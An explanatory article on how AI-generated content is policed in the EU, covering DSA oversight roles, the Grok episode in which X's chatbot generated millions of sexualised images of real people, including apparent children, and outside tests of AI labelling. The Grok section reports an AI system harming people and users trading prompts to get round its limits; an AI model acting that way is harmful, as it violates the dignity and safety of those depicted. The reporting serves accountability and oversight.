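# Independent Third Parties and Platform Self-Policing in the Oversight of AI-Generated Content

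## How AI-generated content is checked, by companies and by outsiders

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that an AI system has made or substantially altered. The best-known kind is the deepfake, a fabricated picture or recording of something a real person never did or said. Companies do most of the checking through self-policing, in which the firm that hosts or produces the content writes the rules, applies them and hears the complaints. Independent third parties, meaning bodies outside both the company and the regulator, also take part. Some report illegal posts, some hear appeals, and others audit companies, study them or test their AI systems.

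In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) governs much of this work. It regulates how online services handle illegal content, complaints and large-scale risks, and it gives several kinds of outsider a legal role. Very little of it concerns AI specifically. Content is illegal if it breaks EU or national law, whatever its form, so a forged intimate photograph goes through the same procedure as a real one. Official figures on moderation therefore tend to cover all online content, without counting AI-generated content separately.

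What an outsider can usefully check depends on where the content comes from. Often a platform only hosts content, such as a video that a user made elsewhere. The company may not know the video exists, and the work consists of finding it and deciding what to do. In other cases a company's own AI system produces the content, as when a chatbot writes a defamatory paragraph about a real person. That paragraph may never be posted publicly, and the user who asked for it may be the only person who can report it. An outsider then has to test the system itself to learn what it will produce and what it refuses.

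The DSA fits companies that host content much better than companies that produce it. Its exemption from liability covers information "provided by a recipient of the service", which poorly describes an answer written by the company's own model. Another EU law, the AI Act, does apply to producers. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that the Act requires companies that make or use AI to label content that looks authentic but is not, from 2 August 2026. Some companies both host and produce content, as X did when its chatbot Grok generated sexualised images that then spread on X.

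### One deepfake, from upload to court

Suppose somebody uploads a fabricated video in which a well-known doctor recommends a worthless medicine.

Platforms usually check content with automated systems first. These can compare a file with fingerprints of known images (hash matching), search it for provenance data such as a watermark or a signed record of how it was made, or run a classifier that estimates whether it is synthetic. A new video matches no fingerprint, and provenance data helps only if the generating tool added it and nobody removed it. Article 8 of the DSA rules out a general duty to monitor content, and under Article 7 companies do not lose their protection from liability just for searching voluntarily and in good faith. Outsiders play a limited part, mainly by supplying fingerprints or uploading test files to see what the platform catches.

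Next, the doctor hears about the video and reports it. Article 16 requires every hosting service to offer an electronic form for this. A proper notice explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact location, normally names the sender and includes a statement of good faith. A host is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, but a notice that lets a diligent company recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination" counts as knowledge, after which the company must act quickly or lose its exemption. Deepfakes are hard to assess under that test because a moderator who has never met the doctor may need persuading that the video is false.

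This is the first stage at which an outsider with formal standing can take part. A trusted flagger is an organisation that a national authority has accredited for its skill in spotting illegal content. It can send the same notice, and the platform must deal with it before ordinary ones. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* makes clear that the platform alone still makes the decision.

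The company then decides and must tell the doctor the outcome. If it removes or demotes the video, it must also give the uploader a statement of reasons that cites the law or contract term it relied on and discloses any use of automation. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025, across all types of content, enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions. So the doctor's complaint will probably be decided under a rule about scams or manipulated media that the platform wrote and can change.

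Whoever loses, including the doctor if the video stayed up, has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the company may not leave it to software alone.

The loser can also go to a dispute body, an outside organisation certified to review moderation decisions. Users choose the body, and the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes the service as usually free or cheap for them. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a highly complex case, and by then a fraudulent video has generally already done its harm. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the ruling is not binding, so a platform that disagrees can leave its decision unchanged. The doctor or the uploader can go to court instead at any stage.

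Auditors and academic researchers study the system that let this video through, though they may never see the video itself. They check whether the platform's reporting, labelling and appeals work as the company claims.

### Who does what under the DSA

Under the DSA, the company carries the main burden, which grows with its size. All hosting services must accept notices and give reasons for restrictions. Online platforms, the hosts that also spread users' posts to the public, must also run an internal complaint system, cooperate with dispute bodies and give trusted flaggers priority, unless they are micro or small firms. The heaviest duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission. Each year they must assess the serious harms their service may cause, which the DSA calls systemic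 risks, take measures against them, and pay for an independent audit. They must also give researchers access to data and keep a compliance department separate from their operations. Article 35 lists prominent labels on deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated images, audio and video, among the measures that a very large service's response "may include". The list does not include labels on text, and the DSA places no equivalent labelling duty on mid-sized platforms.

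Accredited third parties find problems or give a second opinion, but they cannot compel anyone to act. To qualify, a trusted flagger must show expertise, accuracy and independence from platforms. A dispute body must be independent of both platforms and users, including financially, and may not tie its members' pay to the outcome of a case. Trusted flaggers and dispute bodies both publish or file yearly reports. Auditors are also outsiders, but no authority accredits them. Each very large service chooses its own, within legal limits.

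Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that accredits flaggers and dispute bodies and can withdraw that status. It also enforces the DSA against companies whose main EU establishment is in its country. It can inspect premises, order an end to infringements, and impose fines or ask a court to do so. EU users can complain to their own country's coordinator, which passes the case on where necessary. The coordinator in a very large platform's home country also decides which academics count as vetted researchers, who have the right to request internal data.

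The European Commission supervises the very large services. It alone enforces the duties that apply only to them, and it shares enforcement of their other duties with national authorities. The Commission's *Digital Services Act questions and answers* gives the maximum fine as 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission also issues guidance, some of it now about AI. In November 2026, it opened a consultation on new election guidelines for very large services, with a focus on generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026).

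### The case for self-policing and the case against it

Volume and speed are the obvious reasons to leave checking with companies. According to the European Commission, users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions on all types of content through platforms' internal systems by February 2026. That is roughly 200,000 a day. Dispute bodies reviewed a little over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. No existing outside organisation could take over most of the companies' work. Speed matters too, because a deepfake spreading on the eve of an election needs a response within hours.

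Companies also have better data. A platform can see the original file, the history of the account that posted it and the other accounts that posted the same thing. Most of this is invisible from outside, and privacy law would make some of it hard to share. The maker of an image generator knows what filters the generator has and can often change them the same day. Outside checking also costs more, because someone has to pay for outsiders to rebuild knowledge that the company's staff already have.

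A company's commercial interests can lead it to remove too little or too much. Fabricated videos can attract viewers and advertising money, while moderators only cost money. But a platform that leaves an illegal post up after a notice risks liability, whereas one that wrongly deletes a lawful post usually faces little more than an appeal. A cautious company may therefore delete lawful posts, and satire made with AI tools is vulnerable to such removals.

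A company that reviews its own decisions also tends to repeat its own mistakes. The second moderator works from the same rulebook as the first, with the same training and perhaps the same detection software. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, set out the arithmetic of this problem for audits of AI agents, and it carries over to moderation. Let two checkers each miss a share *p* of the faults, and let *ρ* measure how far their misses coincide, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The share that both miss is then

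*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

Suppose, hypothetically, that two checkers each miss 20% of deepfakes. If their errors are independent, only 4% get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do, and if their errors are identical, 20% do, so the second check adds nothing. Adding more reviewers of the same kind does not solve the problem, because at a correlation of 0.5 any number of them is worth no more than two independent ones. This is an argument for outside checkers only to the extent that they work differently from the platform. A flagger that relies on the same commercial deepfake detector as the platform will share its blind spots, even if the two organisations are formally separate.

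The record of internal appeals supports either side. Platforms reversed 30% of those 165 million appealed decisions, or almost 50 million. Only the companies could make corrections at that scale, but each reversal also means the company judged its earlier decision wrong. The figure leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed and appeals that the same company wrongly rejected, and only outsiders could estimate how many of these there are.

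### What makes an outsider independent

An outside body is often independent in some respects but not others. It is therefore more useful to ask who pays it, who appoints it, who can dismiss it and who controls the information it needs than to treat independence as something it either has or lacks, as lawyers and auditors often do.

| Outsider | Who pays | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Who controls the information |
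|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted flagger | Left open by the DSA | National coordinator | National coordinator | Flagger sees mostly what any user sees |
| Dispute body | Mainly the platform, through case fees | National coordinator certifies, user chooses | National coordinator | Platform holds the post and the account history |
| Auditor of a very large service | The audited company | The audited company | The audited company, by hiring another firm | The audited company, with a duty to give access |
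| Vetted researcher | A funder the researcher must disclose | Coordinator in the company's home country | The same coordinator | The company, at the coordinator's request |
| Outside evaluator of an AI model | Varies | Often the developer | Often the developer, by ending access | The developer |

Payment from the company being checked attracts the most suspicion, but it does not by itself show that the checker lacks independence. The Commission charges very large services a yearly fee for supervising them, yet few would say it works for them, because the law fixes how the fee is calculated and the companies cannot choose another regulator. Companies can choose their auditors, so the DSA tries to limit conflicts of interest with three rules: an audit firm may not sell the company related non-audit services in the twelve months before or after the audit, serve the same client for more than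 ten consecutive years, or accept a fee that depends on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends similar limits for audits of companies that build the most advanced AI models, along with public registers of interests and a waiting period for staff who move between auditor and audited company.

Whoever appoints the checkers can choose agreeable ones. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* describes two voluntary flagging schemes, Google's YouTube Priority Flagger Program and Meta's Trusted Partner Programme. The companies manage admission to these schemes, whereas a public authority appoints trusted flaggers under the EU's Digital Services Act. Public appointment has its own risk, because Article 22 of the Act requires trusted flaggers to be independent of platforms but not of governments, or of an industry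 that wants content taken down. A checker can come under the influence of any of these, which is known as capture.

The power to dismiss flaggers affects them mostly because they anticipate its use. A platform cannot strip a flagger of its status, but it can send the coordinator evidence of inaccurate notices. If the coordinator opens an investigation, the flagger's status is suspended until the investigation ends. This is a sensible protection against careless flagging, but it also gives flaggers a reason to avoid antagonizing certain companies.

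Control of information may be the hardest of the four to put right, particularly where the company makes the AI system. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe without permission risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that ample data and computing power can make up for some of the missing access by allowing more extensive tests from outside. Even generous access has limits if the company produces the records. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask whether the audited party could have altered the evidence without anyone noticing, and separately how much of the system the evidence covers. They grade an audit by its weakest feature, not its average. By that standard, an auditor with a faultless contract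 is still not very independent if they see only logs that the company could have edited.

### Four questions for any outside check

Independence is worth paying for only if it improves the result. Whether it did so in a given case comes down to four questions.

1. Did the outsider find what the company missed? A large number of reports is weak evidence, because the company might have caught the same posts unaided.
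2. Was the outsider right? When a dispute body overrules a platform, that establishes a disagreement. Showing who erred takes some further standard, such as a court ruling or a test in which the researchers made the deepfakes themselves and so know the answer.
3. Did the company act? Flaggers, dispute bodies and auditors can all be ignored, at least until a regulator or a court steps in.
4. What could bend the outsider's judgement? The usual suspects are a fee, a hope of reappointment, a sponsor's agenda and dependence on the company for data. An outsider can have all of these and still be right, which is why this has to be asked separately from whether it was.

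## Grok's sexualised images on X

At the end of 2025, Grok began editing photographs on X to undress the people in them. The episode is an unusually direct test of self-policing because a single corporate group ran the image generator, published its output and decided which pictures could stay up.

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X at the time. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a picture, including a photograph of a stranger, and it would post the result publicly.

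### From launch to restriction

xAI had already added a "spicy mode" for sexual content in August 2025, as TechSpot reported. On 29 December X went further and let users edit any image on the platform with one click, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, date the surge in use to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. Over the next nine it posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many.

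*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a message that Grok's account had posted by 3 January, admitting "lapses in safeguards" and promising urgent fixes. A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its managers knew. But they certainly knew about the traffic, because on 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

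X restricted the feature in two steps. On the night of 8–9 January it limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that the second restriction applied in every country, and that X also promised to stop users generating new images of real people in bikinis wherever such images are illegal.

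Both steps left gaps. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly refused requests for bikinis but still granted requests for leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

### How many images there were

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British-American campaign group, published the most detailed count on 22 January. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the group drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X from 29 December to 8 January. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini sorted the sampled images by photorealism, sexual content and apparent age, and staff checked by hand every image that seemed to show a child.

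The results table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* lists 12,995 sexualised images, or 65% of the sample. Of these, 101 appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, which gives estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 that appeared to show children.

Chance matters little for the larger number and more for the smaller one. The standard error of a share *p* in a sample of *n* is

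√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For the images of children, *p* is 0.505% and the standard error is 0.05 percentage points. The 95% range, about two standard errors either way, is 0.41% to 0.60% of all images, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. The same calculation for all sexualised images gives a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million.

Classification errors could shift the larger figure a good deal further. Red Hot Cyber reports that the model had an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that were correctly flagged with the share of all sexualised images that were flagged. The score doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. If every error was a false alarm, the true total would be about 2.7 million, and if every error was a miss, it would be about 3.3 million. The manual check of the images of children removed false alarms but could not recover children the software had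 missed, so as far as classification errors go, 23,000 is more likely to be too low than too high.

The group defined "sexualised" broadly. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the definition included photorealistic people in sexual positions, people in underwear or swimwear, and images depicting sexual fluids. Musk's bikini picture of himself would fit this definition. Because the group did not consider the prompts, it could not distinguish altered photographs of real people from images of people Grok had invented, or tell who had consented. The number of victims among the estimated three million images is therefore unknown. The study also excluded images users made privately in the app or on the website, and it counted some 9,900 cartoon-style images of children separately.

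A smaller finding is more useful for judging X's moderation. Gilmour (2026), in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*, reports that 29 of the 101 images of children were still accessible in posts on X on 15 January, a week after the sampling period ended and a day after X announced its block. One of them was a child's "before-school selfie" that a user had turned into a bikini picture. With only 101 images, the true share could be from about 20% to 38%, but even the low end implies thousands of pictures across the platform. Engadget adds that after X removed a post, the image could still be reached through its direct URL.

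Conger and colleagues, working for The New York Times, made a separate count and published it the same day.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | About 4.6 million | More than 4.4 million |
| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January |
| People counted | Women, men and children | Women |
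| Share sexualised | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

The newspaper used one AI model to find images containing women and another to identify which of those were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. The two extra days in the CCDH study explain little of the gap, because applying the study's 65% to the newspaper's 4.4 million images still gives almost 2.9 million. The remaining difference of about a million comes from whom each team counted and how strictly it defined sexual content, and the newspaper deliberately kept its estimate conservative.

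The campaign group had reasons to dislike X. Musk sued it in 2023 over its collection of data from the platform, and a court dismissed the case, which was on appeal in January 2026. But a newspaper using a different method reached a lower figure of the same order of magnitude, which makes it hard to attribute the group's finding to a grudge. The two counts are not wholly independent. Links in the newspaper's article suggest that it used OpenAI's moderation tool to identify sexual content, so both teams seem to have relied on OpenAI's software, and their counts may share some of its errors.

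### Grok's absence from X's risk reports

The DSA requires X to assess systemic risks in its yearly reports and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined the three yearly reports X has produced and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". On protecting minors, the reports dealt mostly with age checks and children's access to X, which have little to do with adults using X to make sexual pictures of children.

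Whether the omission broke the law depends partly on what counts as X's service. The DSA's duty to assess risks covers a platform's service "and its related systems". Vergnolle, who studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok, says Grok comes in three variants and argues that it is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it either way. X could object that Grok is a separate product, with its own app and website, and that a platform need not assess every product its parent company sells. Vergnolle's argument is strongest for the Grok account that posts on X, because its images appear on the platform like any other user's. Her argument is harder to apply to images that a user makes in the standalone app and never shares.

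A yearly report also could not have assessed an editing feature that did not yet exist, so the duty to report before a launch is the better test in this case. Vergnolle overstates the CCDH figure when she writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure is a central estimate, so the true number could be lower or higher, and it includes pictures of children in swimwear, whose legality depends on the image and the country.

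X's yearly independent audit, for which it has changed auditors, gives an outsider another chance to notice such a gap. A legal scholar could find this one because the EU requires platforms to publish their risk reports, which British law does not generally require. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, would not disclose whether X had submitted its risk assessment when asked in a Freedom of Information request (2026). Companies must complete a risk assessment, but they have to submit it only if Ofcom formally asks.

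### The investigations

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January. The two main questions in its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) are whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok into its service, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before doing so. The Commission also widened a case begun in 2023 over how X selects the posts that users see.

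The Commission had first used lighter measures, asking X how it assessed risks and ordering it to keep documents about Grok (Euronews, 2026). Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament, cited a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that American tariff threats had earlier halted the investigation. Trade pressure may therefore have affected the Commission's timing, though a political group's account of a press report is weak evidence.

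Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, explains that the Commission may impose measures if X does not change significantly, or accept commitments if it does. On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the investigation opened, Vergnolle described the outcome as still undecided. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week, and she asks whether new rules help much when regulators have yet to enforce the old ones.

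Ofcom had moved sooner, opening an investigation on 12 January, but it had narrower powers under British law. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet generally fall outside the Online Safety Act unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. It could therefore investigate what appeared on X but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. In February and March, it tested X and Grok using accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. By 14 October, the investigation had narrowed to illegal content, and Ofcom was still deciding whether it had grounds for a provisional finding against X (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

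AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued the companies on 23 November under state consumer protection laws. Virginia argues that the companies misled the public about their safeguards, and it seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation.

### The company's account

X and xAI have mainly blamed the users who asked for the images. An X spokesperson told TechSpot that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content face the same consequences as people who upload it. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that it removed such material, acted against accounts and reported offenders to the police where necessary.

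xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company. In a statement that AsiaOne quoted in November, the company said that it tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". It has also brought at least three federal lawsuits against users whom it accuses of making sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. The company has a point about changing tactics, because users did trade prompts designed to get round Grok's limits. Virginia replies that the company was slow to deal with those prompts even when users shared them openly.

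The state's complaint also describes choices the company made before any user tried to evade a filter. Grok's published instructions were to "assume good intent", and they stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" need not mean a minor. Vergnolle cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. These are allegations and press accounts, and no court has yet ruled on them in the Virginia case, but lawsuits against individual users would not reverse the decisions they describe.

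Later checks found the countermeasures incomplete. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June the magazine Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes, of celebrities and an American elected official, still accessible on Grok's website. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people after users said the subjects did not consent. According to Clubic, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a stock market filing.

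### Which pressure changed Grok

X announced its block on 14 January. The two large counts appeared on 22 January and the Commission opened its formal case on 26 January, so they cannot have caused the block.

Rougher measurements existed earlier. In December, Copyleaks, which makes software that detects AI content, estimated that Grok was producing about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*. The researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, TechSpot reported. On 7 January, a day or two before the limit to paying users, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that fights child sexual abuse online, announced that it had seen criminal images of children on the dark web. In *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026), the foundation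 said that users there credited Grok with making them. Any of these may have added to the pressure, and they gave journalists and officials firmer evidence than anecdotes.

X's own monitoring is hard to trust. The company could see the surge as it happened, yet it left image creation open to everyone for more than a week while Musk promoted the feature. Volume fell at once when X imposed the paid limit, so the company evidently had an effective control all along.

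Pressure from regulators best fits the timing of X's restrictions. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and X limited image generation to paying users by that deadline. NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reports that Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called the change "an insult" because paying users could still make the images. Ofcom opened its formal investigation on 12 January, and two days later X extended the restrictions to paying users. *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) described a worldwide government backlash by 6 January, and a letter from Ireland's Labour Party (2026) quotes the Commission's warning that X had to fix the tool "quickly". The dates alone don't show which government mattered most.

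The press deserves part of the credit, because Ofcom gave "deeply concerning reports" as its reason for acting. Apple and Google had not removed the apps from their stores when Engadget reported on the CCDH study, despite an open letter from 28 women's groups and other organisations.

Better evidence may exist in Ofcom's correspondence with X from that week. Ofcom refused the information request for it because the law forbids the regulator to disclose what it learns about a business without that business's consent. It has been more open about a different problem, its finding that accounts without verified ages could sometimes reach pornography on X. Ofcom says that X changed its systems immediately after hearing of the fault. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, but it is a clearer example of a regulator's finding leading to a repair than anything in the January record.

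X restricted Grok's public account, which Ofcom could investigate, but left the app and website open, where Ofcom's powers over image creation were much weaker. This also suggests that legal exposure shaped X's response. However, bad publicity would explain the same pattern, since everyone could see the images on the public account.

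## Outside tests of how platforms label AI-generated content

A label leaves AI-generated content online but tells viewers that AI made it. Labels are meant to prevent deception. They would have done little for the people whom users undressed with Grok, because a picture can humiliate somebody even when everyone knows it is fake. Labeling is unusually easy for outsiders to check, since anybody can make an AI video, post it and see whether a label appears.

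### How a label reaches the viewer

The process starts with the generator. One way it can attach provenance data is to write a metadata record into the file, next to the picture or sound. The best-known format is Content Credentials, which an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains. The record names the tool that made the file and carries a digital signature, which lets software detect alterations but does not stop anyone from deleting the whole record.

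The generator can also add a watermark, a set of tiny changes to the pixels or sound that people do not notice but a matching detector recognises. Watermarks are harder to remove than metadata, but they can fail too. EBU Spotlight (2026), a service of the European Broadcasting Union, found that Google's detector failed to flag a photograph of a screen showing an image made with Google's AI.

When a user uploads the file, the platform usually compresses it, and its software may discard the metadata in the process. If the platform reads the metadata first, it can add a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps run C2PA, told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that platforms sometimes use the data internally without displaying it. When a platform does add a label, it may appear on the video itself or in a description that viewers have to open. Uploaders can also declare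 AI content themselves, even if the file carries no provenance data.

A missing label can therefore be the fault of the generator, the upload software or the platform's display policy. A tester has to inspect the file before and after posting it to determine which is responsible.

### The tests of 2025 and 2026

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test from October 2025. The reporters made one video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube added a disclosure, placing the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see. All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials, so viewers could not check the video's origin themselves.

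One video is weak evidence of how often a platform labels AI content. Indicator ran a larger test the same month, publishing 516 posts on five platforms over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second test, from March 2026.

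| Test | Files or posts | Platforms | Generators | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video, posted eight times | 8 | Sora | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 5 | Several, including Google's, Meta's and TikTok's | 33% overall; 55% on Pinterest, the best |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | 5 | Tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 14% of images on Instagram |

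All these figures cover only AI-generated content. The testers made the files themselves, so they knew which posts should have been labeled. The companies that replied to Indicator in 2025 did not dispute its findings.

The percentages depend on which companies' tools the test used. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI in the March test and nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but not Google. Both platforms scored 67%, as one would expect if each company's tools had supplied about a third of the files. Had the test used only OpenAI's tools, both would have scored 100%, and with only Meta's tools LinkedIn would have scored zero.

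Mismatched formats caused the failures. Google and OpenAI record the AI origin in Content Credentials, but they use different versions of the standard, and Pinterest's software could read only OpenAI's simpler version. Meta's generator writes the same information into an older type of photo metadata, which LinkedIn does not examine. Instagram seems to read the older type but ignore Content Credentials. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, recommends that generators write both. IPTC has an interest in this advice because it maintains the older format, but following it would fix most of the failures IPTC describes.

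The conditions also favoured the platforms. The March files came from three large companies that have publicly committed to identifying AI content, and Indicator calls labelling such files "relatively straightforward". Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that attaches no provenance data. Partial labelling may even help them, because viewers used to labels may assume an unlabelled video is real. A count of labels also omits cases where a platform labels a genuine photograph as AI.

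### Promises and explanations

Meta, LinkedIn and Google all said in 2024 that they would help people recognise AI-generated content, but their specific commitments were narrower. According to The Washington Post, TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, whereas Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images. X left the coalition behind the standard after Elon Musk bought the company, and Snapchat seems never to have had ties to it. The newspaper's video test therefore showed TikTok and LinkedIn breaking a promise, but several of the other platforms had made no such promise. Meta's commitment did cover images, yet its platform Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images in a test in March.

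The companies mostly attribute the gaps to unfinished work. A Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that "adoption will take time". In The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025), Meta said it could not always label every AI video, especially as the technology was changing so fast. OpenAI, in the same article, called for "an ecosystem-wide effort" because people make and share AI videos with many different tools.

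Both points are fair for files without provenance data, but neither explains why a company would fail to label the output of its own generator, or why members of the same coalition could not read one another's records. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, all sit on the coalition's steering committee, which exists to coordinate between companies.

Four of the five platforms labelled a larger share of the test content in March than in October, and Google had begun adding Content Credentials more consistently. Instagram, the worst performer, did not improve. Publicity from the tests may have contributed to the improvements, but the timing does not show that the tests caused them. New labelling laws in California and the EU were only months away, and the companies had said all along that their systems would improve.

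Neither publication needed the platforms to appoint it or approve its findings. Indicator sells memberships to readers. The Washington Post disclosed a content partnership with OpenAI, but its article criticised OpenAI at some length for its safeguards, including for keeping its watermark detector for internal use.

### What the EU now requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. People and organisations that use a generator professionally, whom the Act calls deployers, must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

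Neither duty falls on a platform that only hosts the content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that such platforms are not deployers, though they strongly encourage them to preserve the marks. Private individuals are also exempt. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. The AI Act would therefore not prohibit most of the platform failures in the tests above. A very large platform may still have to label deepfakes under the DSA's rules on systemic risk.

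The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) turns the general duties into technical ones. Companies that sign must normally mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and texts shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) need neither. The marks should survive ordinary changes such as compression, cropping and screenshots. Signatories must also offer a free detector for their own content, with unlimited use for groups including journalists, trusted flaggers and independent researchers. The detectors must work together by 2 February 2027, so that a person checking a video does not have to try each company's tool. That would address the kind of mismatch that the March test exposed, at least for people who use a detector. Platforms can still choose whether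 to keep the metadata and show a label.

Six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office led the drafting of the code. More than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments contributed over three rounds of consultation, according to the European Commission. Companies that would have to follow the code thus helped to shape it, which is a common route to regulatory capture. But at least one late change went against them. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) reports that the final text dropped an option for companies to avoid watermarking text. Google and Meta signed in July 2026 while warning of regulatory complexity.

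The provisions on testing are more lenient. Signatories must test their marks and detectors before launch and regularly afterwards, but they may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. The code calls for low error rates but sets no figure. Signatories "may involve independent experts" but do not have to. This is self-policing backed by a regulator, without any equivalent of the yearly independent audit that the DSA requires of very large services.

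National market surveillance authorities, which normally check product safety, do most of the enforcement. The AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large platforms and search engines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. By September 2026, 95 organisations had signed the part for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the European Commission's (2026) list did not include TikTok, X or xAI. These three have the same legal duties as the signatories and must show in some other way that they meet them.

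Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking and detection rules. For *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies in August and ran 243 tests. Seven companies had no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. The article says the seven seem to be in breach of current law. That may be right in California, where the law applied at once to generators with at least a million users, but most of the seven still had four months to comply with the EU rules.

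EBU Spotlight cites a Reuters analysis from July in which Meta's detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own images after cropping, one of the most common edits people make before sharing a picture. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

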